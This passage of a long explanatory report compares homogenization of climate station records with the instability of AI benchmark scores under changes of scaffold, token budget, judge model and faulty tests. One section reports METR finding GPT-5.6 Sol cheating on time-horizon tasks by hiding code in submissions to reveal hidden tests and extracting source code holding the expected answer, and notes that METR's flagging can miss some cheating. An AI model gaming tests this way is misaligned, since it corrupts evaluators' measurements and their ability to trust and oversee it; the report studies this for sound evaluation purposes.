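Somebody had to choose the pairwise algorithm's many settings, such as how many neighbours to use and how strong the evidence for a break must be. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012), in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*, identified 17 of these settings and created 100 versions of the algorithm by drawing plausible values at random. They ran these and the standard version on eight artificial copies of the American network, which they made by sampling climate simulations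 at the sites of about 7,200 real stations. Thorne designed the breaks and kept them secret from Williams and Menne, the algorithm's developers, until all the runs were finished.

One copy had no breaks, and no version of the algorithm noticeably changed its national trend. In another, the breaks were large but equally likely to go up or down, and the corrected trends clustered around the true one. The other six copies had breaks that tended to go in one direction, as in the real American record. Every version moved the national trends in these six towards the truth, but most did not move them far enough.

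The remaining errors therefore tend to be under-corrections. If most breaks shift the readings in one direction, the breaks that the algorithm misses probably do too, so their effect stays in the record. Missed breaks at neighbouring stations also distort the estimated size of a station's own break, and when they shift readings in the same direction as that break, the correction is too small.

The amount of error that remains depends mainly on the size and number of the breaks. In one copy, readings at 70% of the stations shifted within a seven-year period in the 1980s, mostly in the same direction, on top of many other breaks. The standard version still removed more than 95% of the error in the national trend. The hardest copy had about ten mostly small breaks per station, and all versions left much of the error. On average, four of each station's breaks were undocumented and biased its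 readings in the same direction by 0.075°C each, or 0.3°C in total. Most of these four would be too small to detect individually.

Williams and colleagues found that the underlying climate mattered much less than the pattern of breaks. This seems to hold for national averages but not for single stations. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024), in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, added identical breaks to simulations from 17 climate models. The typical error in station trends after correction ranged from 0.15 to 0.39°C per century. It was larger where the differences between two stations were more autocorrelated, meaning that one month's difference tended to resemble the previous month's. The algorithm's threshold for detecting a break assumes no autocorrelation, so the algorithm can flag slow natural fluctuations as breaks.

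Williams and colleagues also ran all their versions on the real American data:

| | Before the algorithm | Lowest version | Median | Highest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima, 1900–2010 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Maxima, 1979–2010 | 0.179 | 0.197 | 0.270 | 0.307 |
| Minima, 1900–2010 | 0.074 | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.099 |
| Minima, 1979–2010 | 0.308 | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.288 |

*US temperature trends in °C per decade, from Williams and colleagues. The input already includes the correction for observing times.*

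For daily maxima, every version of the algorithm increased the warming trend. Since the simulations showed that the algorithm tends to correct too little, Williams and colleagues conclude that the official record probably underestimates the warming in maxima. For minima since 1900, the correction can raise or lower the trend depending on the settings, so the case for a correction in either direction is weak.

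The true value may lie outside the range from lowest to highest, because all the versions compare neighbours in the same way and tend to under-correct. The experiment still provided a useful check on the correction for observing times. When Williams and colleagues left that correction out and let the standard algorithm find the breaks itself, they got almost the same trends in maximum temperatures.

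### A network built to need no correction

Artificial data contains only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. In 2001, partly in response to criticism of the older stations, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began building the Climate Reference Network. Its stations stand in rural places away from direct urban influence, and each has three calibrated sensors that take a reading every two seconds. By 2004, the stations covered the country reasonably well.

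Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, compared the old stations with the new reference stations from 2004 to 2015. Menne and Williams co-wrote the paper, so it wasn't an outside audit, but the team also reran the algorithm without the reference stations so that the old records wouldn't be corrected with the data used to judge them.

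The comparison covered 651 pairs of old stations and new reference stations within 100 miles of each other. After correction, the trends at the old stations were much closer to those at the reference stations, especially where they had differed most. The remaining differences were about as large as those between pairs of reference stations, so they may largely reflect real local variation.

The comparison couldn't show whether the corrections had improved the national trend. They barely changed it over these years because the breaks at different stations roughly cancelled. The corrections that matter most for the American trend are those for the switch to morning readings and electronic thermometers, and most of those changes came before 2004. The evidence for that earlier period is only indirect. Vose, Applequist and colleagues (2012), in *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the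 U.S. Historical Climatology Network*, looked at six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model. The reanalyses' average US trend for 1979–2008 was 0.342°C per decade, close to the 0.327°C in the corrected station data.

The comparison with the reference stations also revealed an error that the algorithm had missed. Even after correction, maximum temperatures rose more slowly at the old stations than at the reference stations. The gap was widespread and grew steadily over the period, which suggests a problem with the instruments rather than with a few bad sites. Unlike most of the old stations, the reference stations use fans to draw air past their sensors. If the old sensors all drift in the same way, comparing them with each other can't reveal the drift.

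### Errors that neighbours share

A break that affects a whole network in the same month stays in the regional average. A gradual changeover is easier to correct because stations that have switched can be compared with stations that haven't, which helps explain why the algorithm still worked when 70% of stations shifted within seven years. Even then, clean neighbours may be scarce, which is why the algorithm adjusted only 55% of the breaks it found in the simulations by Chan and colleagues. They suggest repeating the procedure, so that neighbours corrected in the first round can be used to correct remaining breaks in the second.

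Changes shared by many stations are probably more common in real networks than in the blind test. Venema and colleagues examined the corrections that several programs had made and found a weak positive correlation between stations' corrections in the real networks (0.09) and a slightly negative one in the artificial networks (−0.04). The regional averages in the test therefore had less error to begin with, and the scores may be a poor guide to how well the methods remove shared errors.

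Corrections can also spread gradual drift from neighbouring stations to one that has not drifted. Suppose a rural thermometer suddenly starts to read 0.3°C too low, while growing towns warm all its neighbours by an extra 0.01°C a year. An analyst estimates the size of the break by comparing the station's average difference from its neighbours in the 20 years before and after the break. The midpoints of these periods are 20 years apart, so the neighbours gain 0.2°C of urban warming between them. The rural station therefore appears to have dropped by 0.5°C instead of 0.3°C, and the correction adds 0.2°C of false warming to its record.

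By the same arithmetic, if an urban station has mostly rural neighbours, each correction tends to remove some of its urban warming. Whether homogenization reduces or spreads urban warming depends on whether rural or urban stations are more common nearby.

Critics have called this spreading of errors "blending". O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records*, argue that corrected records converge on the network's average, including any error that most stations share. They repeat an earlier proposal to correct rural stations mainly with rural neighbours. They also acknowledge that other studies, some by the algorithm's developers, conclude that the algorithm removes much of the urban warming in American records. Both views could be right for different networks.

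### Breaks that change from day to day

O'Neill and colleagues studied the Global Historical Climatology Network, NOAA's worldwide collection of monthly temperatures. NOAA adds new data and reruns the pairwise algorithm almost daily. Outside the United States, it does so without station histories. O'Neill began saving the results in 2011 and had 3,689 different updates ten years later. He and colleagues from across Europe then compared the breaks the algorithm had found with the histories of more than 800 stations.

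In the current version of the dataset, 64% of the breaks appeared in fewer than a quarter of the updates, and 16% appeared in more than three quarters. Only 19% of the breaks fell within a year of a documented change at the station, and 67% had no documented change within three years. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that many of the corrections may be spurious.

Their detailed example, the station at Cheb in the Czech Republic, helps to interpret these percentages. Over 1,770 updates, the algorithm placed breaks there on 18 different dates. Two breaks appeared in every update, including a drop of 0.45°C in April 1955 that coincided with a change of instrument. Seven appeared in no more than 5% of updates. In 77% of updates, the algorithm also placed a small upward step on one of three dates in 2012 and 2013. This was probably a single break with an uncertain date, but the study counted each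 date separately.

Counting dates in this way makes the corrections look less stable than they are on a typical day. The two permanent breaks are only 11% of the dates at Cheb. But each rare break is absent from most updates, so the permanent ones make up a larger share of the breaks in an average update, between 28% and 58% judging from the frequencies that O'Neill and colleagues report. The total correction at Cheb still varied considerably, and was between −0.8 and −0.5°C per century in only 59% of updates.

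The poor match with station histories is also ambiguous, because the histories are incomplete, even in the well-documented American network. But incomplete histories can't explain why a break from decades ago is detected one day but not the next. Most likely, the evidence for the break is close to the detection threshold, so a slight change in the data or in the choice of neighbouring stations can change whether it is detected. That could happen with a small real break as well as with a false one.

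The missed breaks are harder to excuse. An earlier study by some of the same authors examined five updates for Valentia Observatory in Ireland. The station moved in 2001, and measurements at both sites showed the new one was 0.3°C cooler. None of the five updates contained a break for the move, and none of their breaks matched any of the station's four documented changes.

Steirou and Koutsoyiannis (2012) had raised similar doubts in *Investigation of methods for hydroclimatic data homogenization*. They complained that station histories rarely supported the corrections and that many of them weren't statistically significant. They studied an older version of the global dataset, for which NOAA had used a different algorithm.

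Chan and colleagues later addressed part of this criticism by revising the pairwise algorithm to allow for autocorrelation. With long records and a moderate autocorrelation of 0.3, the threshold for a break has to be more than 1.7 times as high as in the original method. They report that the breaks found by the revised algorithms correspond with the available station histories. A higher threshold should remove some false breaks, but it won't help with real breaks that are too small to detect.

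*Automated Homogenisation of Early Instrumental Temperature Data at the Global Scale* (Lundstad, Dobler and colleagues, 2026, preprint) applied three programs, including the pairwise algorithm, to a worldwide collection of 3,632 early temperature series. One program found many more breaks than the other two, but the three sets of corrected records differed less from each other than from the uncorrected data. All three programs rely on neighbouring stations and could share the same errors, which weakens their agreement as evidence that the corrections are accurate.

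O'Neill and colleagues give good reason to distrust the correction at a particular station on a particular day. They don't show that the regional averages are wrong, because they did not calculate how the unstable breaks affected long-term regional trends.

### One station or a whole network

Regional and global averages still differ between research groups. According to Chan and colleagues, NOAA's corrected land temperatures for 1880–1940, relative to recent decades, are on average 0.02°C cooler than Berkeley Earth's and 0.14°C cooler than those of Britain's Climatic Research Unit. In some years the gap between estimates reaches 0.2°C. Chan's own corrected data show 1.65°C of warming on land between 1880–1900 and 2010–22, so a disagreement of 0.14°C doesn't put the warming in doubt. But the corrections in Chan's data add only about 0.23°C over the whole record, and the groups agree much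 better on the direction of the correction than on its size.

Averaging across stations reduces error only to the extent that the stations' errors are unrelated. In the American simulations with breaks in both directions, the national trend came out about right even though some breaks were too small to detect. Averaging helped much less in Venema's networks, which had a mean of seven or eight stations. PRODIGE's typical error for one station was 0.32°C per century. Averaging would have reduced this to about 0.12 if the errors had been unrelated, but the error for network averages was 0.27. Most of the remaining error was common to the whole network. Sets of comparable AI records are also small, so their corrected averages could have the same weakness.

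A correction can be badly wrong for a single station even if the regional average is accurate. The national trend would hardly change if the algorithm missed a 0.3°C drop at one station and overestimated a similar drop at another. But a record that ignored Valentia's move in 2001 would misstate how much Valentia had warmed, and anyone correcting it would need the measurements from both sites.

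## How much do scaffolds and token budgets move an AI score?

Evaluators can run last year's model under this year's scaffold for as long as the developer keeps the model available, whereas climatologists can't remeasure the temperatures of 1955 with a new thermometer. Several research groups have held models and tasks fixed and changed only the scaffold or the token budget. Some of these changes made no detectable difference, while one moved the score by more than 80 percentage points.

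### What a scaffold decides

On a long task, the scaffold chooses what text the model reads at each step and turns the model's text output into actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* divides this work into building the context, running tools, parsing the model's output, retrying after errors, summarising earlier steps and deciding when to stop. The design of each part can raise or lower the score of an unchanged model.

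A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a task outgrows that limit, the scaffold has to drop or summarise earlier steps, and a bad summary can lose an observation the model needs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models work past the limit by using a scaffold that replaced earlier steps with the model's own summary whenever the accumulated text exceeded 130,000 tokens.

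Extra tools can raise or lower a score. *Stop Comparing* reports that adding a search assistant raised SWE-bench Pro scores by about two points, enough to reverse the order of two models. It also cites a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

Parsing errors can make a correct answer count as a failure. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. Changes made by model providers can cause similar trouble. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* how OpenAI broke several scaffolds by removing one setting from its API for two models. They also found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling users,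 so a model may have changed even when a comparison treats it as the same.

A scaffold that handles errors well can hide the differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the models had to do all this themselves and the grader checked their records against the true ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were needed to reveal these differences, because the old grader had given invented records the same score as correct ones.

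### The same model under two scaffolds

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) because comparisons on equal terms were rare. Only two of the nine benchmarks they chose had earlier results for four or more of their nine models under a common scaffold. They made 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, and tried more than one scaffold on several benchmarks.

The most quoted gaps come from a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks under SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing code, and 34% under HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort solved 46% under SWE-Agent and 12% under HAL's scaffold, and o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower under HAL's. The paper credits HAL for these scores, but Sonnet 4.5 is not among the nine models in HAL's 2025 study, so its scores probably come from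 a later entry on HAL's online leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*.

A gap of 34 points is 17 tasks out of 50, too many to explain by chance. It is 1.4 logits for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.8 for GPT-5, about twice the "large" step of 0.8 in the earlier trend calculation. But these are extreme cases that compare a specialised tool with a general one. *Stop Comparing* cites more moderate figures from Epoch AI, which found that scaffolds moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

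METR found a much smaller effect when it compared its usual scaffolds with the model developers' own coding products, which many people expected to do better. Its usual scaffolds are ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then resampled the results many times. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

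Yet *Stop Comparing*, citing a leaderboard run by Morph, reports that Claude Code had raised the score of the same Opus 4.5 by 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro. Both results may be right, since the tasks and the rival scaffolds were different. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests involve no human input. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. Time horizons are also uncertain enough that METR could have missed a moderate gain.

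Small samples can also exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Zhang and colleagues found that switching among the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds changed one model's score by as much as 0.267 and changed the ranking of models. They tested each combination of model and scaffold on only 15 tasks, so the largest gap was four tasks. When they reran one combination, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or by two tasks, so chance alone can produce half of the largest gap.

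### Small effects on safety questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that scaffolds may not matter much. It tested each of six models directly and through three scaffolds, on four safety benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The October 2026 version includes 60,112 scored answers, slightly fewer than the 62,808 quoted in later work.

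On average, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which divides a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. The division usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering an open-ended question.

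Question format mattered more than the scaffold. Switching identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different graders. In a follow-up experiment, every copy of the model received the whole question in its original format. On multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were satisfactory with the scaffold, and the same number were satisfactory without it. On open-ended questions, 837 were satisfactory with the scaffold and 843 without it.

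These results are consistent with the large gaps in coding tests, because a scaffold can do little on a question that needs one answer, and *Stop Comparing* limits its claim to long tasks with many steps. But the averages in Gringras's study hide large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. These changes average to a gain of one point, so an analyst who corrected both models' scores by that amount would leave each score wrong by nearly 18 points.

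### A different offset for each model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested for the same kind of interaction in capability scores. GAIA's questions for general assistants may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each, under ReAct and two more structured scaffolds. One of these divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other has the model write a complete plan before it starts.

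On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A software fault made many of the Claude runs fail under the structured scaffolds. Leaving out the affected runs increases the gap to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the study's headline figure of 28 points depends on excluding them. ReAct had a web browser while the other scaffolds had a search tool, so the gaps may partly reflect differences in tools rather than planning.

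On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. The planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct on those questions for the Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. METR's preliminary results also differ by model, with Opus 4.5 doing better under ReAct and GPT-5 under Triframe. If a record switched scaffolds between two model generations, no single offset would put all these models back on the old scale.

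Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how far two scaffolds agree about which models are better. They use HAL's data and split the variation in results, on the logit scale, into separate sources. Their measure of agreement is

inter-scaffold reliability = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + P + e/n)

M is the variance between models that persists under any scaffold. T is the variance from models being better at particular tasks, P is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and e is the remaining variance, including chance. The number of tasks is n. With many tasks, the formula approaches M/(M + P), so it is close to 1 when changing the scaffold affects all models similarly.

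The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Their 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947) but don't overlap. Some other benchmarks have less data. For USACO, a set of programming-competition problems, HAL had 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Only one model had run under both scaffolds, so any estimate for that benchmark depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

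A scaffold change can disrupt a long record even when reliability is high. If a new scaffold raised every model's score by 0.8 logits, the order of the models and the reliability would stay the same, but the record would have a large break. Reliability measures the part of the problem that a constant correction can't fix.

On Online Mind2Web, the ranking of models had a reliability of 0.148, and Hardy and colleagues calculate that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The ranking of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every HAL benchmark, because the fit between model and scaffold then counts as part of what is being measured.

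*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a small selection of tasks ranks complete systems in the same order as the full benchmark. It studied 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that rankings remained stable, even for scaffolds left out of the analysis. This doesn't imply that models keep their order when someone changes their scaffold. The paper's result for absolute scores is more relevant to correcting a record. A formula that predicted full scores from the selected tasks explained up to 90% of the variance when it could draw on other systems with the same scaffold, and up to 65% when the scaffold was new.

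### More tokens

Changing a token budget can change a score abruptly. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent with a budget of 115,000 output tokens completed 1 of 48 construction tasks, because it usually ran out of tokens before it had written anything. With 230,000 tokens it completed 32 of 62. In a small control experiment, the agent had the larger budget but its instructions still mentioned the smaller one. It succeeded in all four attempts, so the limit itself had caused the failures, rather than what the agent had read about it.

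McFadyen and colleagues ran a broader test for the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
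|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

*Average gains across six models, from McFadyen and colleagues. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.*

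All six models' scores on TerminalBench were still rising at the largest budget tested. The benchmark looks insensitive to budget only because its usual budget was already close to that maximum. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because it is based on 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

The scoring method in this study also favours long runs. An attempt counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, so using more tokens can never lower its score. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing more than one answer added 14.4 points, while nearly doubling the tokens added 0.3.

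Two evaluations with the same total token budget may not be comparable if they divide it differently. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) divided 10,000 tokens in nine ways between proposing a solution, running it and reviewing it. On 15 hard coding tasks, the success rate was 93.3% when most of the budget went to proposals and about 7% under the worst division.

Larger budgets don't always raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets improved results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but not consistently on a test of investigating attacks. Agents in the second test often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the crucial clue.

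Newer models make better use of large budgets, which is the main difficulty for a historical record. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors did. A fixed budget that is generous for an old model may therefore limit a new one and make progress look too slow. However, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, which partly offsets this effect. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations by testing every model at the same wide range of budgets.

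### Which record for which danger?

The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in practical abilities came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models, and that METR's chart misses this progress. The essay also claims that METR doesn't test models inside these products, but a reply from METR's side under the essay corrects this. METR's comparison gives little sign that using the products would change its results, though that doesn't settle whether better scaffolds should count as progress in AI.

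In a fixed-protocol record, every model has the same scaffold, prompts and token budget, so changes in these can't explain differences between scores. This suits claims about whether newly trained models are more dangerous than their predecessors. However, the chosen scaffold may suit some models more than others, so Hardy and colleagues advise testing the same models under several scaffolds. Averaging over four scaffolds reduces the variance from the fit between model and scaffold to a quarter of what it would be with one.

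A best-elicited record gives each model the best scaffold and budget that evaluators can find, so improvements in both count as real progress. It is the better guide to what a capable attacker could do now. A model that fails under a plain scaffold may succeed under a good one, so a low fixed-protocol score is weak evidence of safety. Starace quotes an example from a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

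Best-elicited scores also depend on how hard the evaluators tried. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the rest, and such uneven effort can distort a trend. Published research is often far from the best available conditions. Starace reports that Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers evaluating language models and found a median "publication elicitation gap" of 10.85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is how far the published evaluations lagged behind the frontier at the time of testing. The gap reflects how researchers report their evaluations as well as how they run them, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of a scaffold.

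McFadyen and colleagues suggest using results at high budgets to judge what well-funded attackers could do, and results at low budgets to judge how accessible a dangerous capability is to everyone else. Neither kind of result is enough to show that a particular product is safe, because a scaffold's effect can differ so much between models. Gringras recommends testing the model in the exact configuration that people will use.

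Releasing a model's weights to the public calls for more caution, because people can keep building better scaffolds for the model and the developer can't withdraw it. Even the best score evaluators obtain before release is only a lower bound on what the model may eventually do.

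## How much do graders, benchmark revisions and contamination move a score?

Scaffolds and token budgets affect what a model produces. The score also depends on how a grader marks the answers, whether the questions are sound, and whether they were in the model's training data. The grader's effect is often the easiest to study, because evaluators can store a model's answers and regrade them years later.

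### One set of answers, several judges

When answers are too open-ended for test code to check, evaluators often have another AI model, called a judge, grade them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares eight judges on the same answers from four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax. In three of the datasets, the judges picked the better of two answers, and human labels determined which choice was right.

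Larger judges did better on some datasets but not on others. LLMBar contains 419 pairs designed to mislead a judge. The smallest Qwen3 model chose correctly in 46.3% of them, slightly below chance, and the largest in 67.8%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the smallest scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. Accuracy on the paired datasets changed by at most 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

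That doesn't make it safe to swap one MiniMax judge for the next in the middle of a record. The study measured how often the judges were right, not how much the tested models' scores would move. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of the pairs. If one of them favours long answers, replacing it will lower the scores of wordy models even if the new judge is no more accurate. The newest MiniMax still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers. Majority votes hardly helped, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

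Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having the old and new versions of three judges rate the same machine-learning research proposals.

| Judge | Shift in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% |
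| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

*Effect of a new judge version on unchanged proposals, with shifts in standard deviations, from Zhang and Yang.*

Some of the reshuffling is random, because a judge doesn't always give the same proposal the same score. More seriously, the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals an identical score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it still found more in the bad proposals than in the good ones. The same version could also still tell good code from bad, so the fault depended on the subject.

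A constant shift in scores is easy to correct, but a new judge may also put the proposals in a different order. If two proposals tied under the old judge but not under the new one, no formula that uses only the old score can produce both new scores. Zhang and Yang found that the best single conversion corrected the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. If a judge gives almost every proposal the same score, no conversion can recover the differences between them.

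Sometimes a new judge makes almost no difference. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' stored answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. The largest change was in GPT-5.4's own score, which was slightly higher when GPT-5.4 was the judge. Many of these tasks probably have short answers that leave little room for judgement.

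*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real workplace sessions, found that capable judges broadly agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, but used different absolute scales. It advises against mixing their scores in one leaderboard. A historical record mixes scores in the same way if its judge changed partway through.

A judge may also change without anyone deciding to replace it. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared judges on 500 fixed pairs of answers and notes that some of the disagreement between its May and August runs may come from changes to the hosted model. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that graders, policies and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the scores in its main safety table with scores published elsewhere.

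### When the model cheats

The rule for what counts as a success can matter much more than the choice of judge. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run under its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

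| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

*Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules, from METR.*

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every six months, the choice of rule shifts the result by the equivalent of more than two years of progress.

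Each of the three rules has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it might have done honestly. If cheating counts as success, finding the answer key is treated as evidence of skill at long software projects. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. The two higher estimates are also far above 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements beyond 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

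METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That may be reasonable for a safety assessment, but a result interpreted using the trend can't also be independent evidence for it.

Applying the same rule to every model doesn't make the record homogeneous either. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as failure lowers their scores more than older models' scores. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers make the final decision. Any cheating this process misses still counts as success. METR thinks prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat, so even a small change to the instructions could affect the record.

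### Tests that reject correct answers

Test code applies its rule consistently, but the rule may be wrong. OpenAI tried to fix this with SWE-bench Verified. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three engineers to each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

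In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. For example, the tests for one problem in a mathematics library cover three faults, only one of which is in the description.

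The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model had trouble with them. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 unaudited problems. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks,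 compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means 587 passes, but only 531 tasks remain without the 200 broken ones. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second, so they can't account for all of these passes. The model may have guessed some unstated requirements from the surrounding code or seen the solutions in training.

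### A break that grows with the score

Suppose a benchmark's grader rejects every answer to 10% of the questions, and these questions are otherwise as difficult as the rest. A model that would score 30% with correct grading will score 27%, and one that would score 90% will score 81%. When the maintainers remove the faulty questions, the weaker model's score rises by 3 points and the stronger model's by 9, although neither model has improved.

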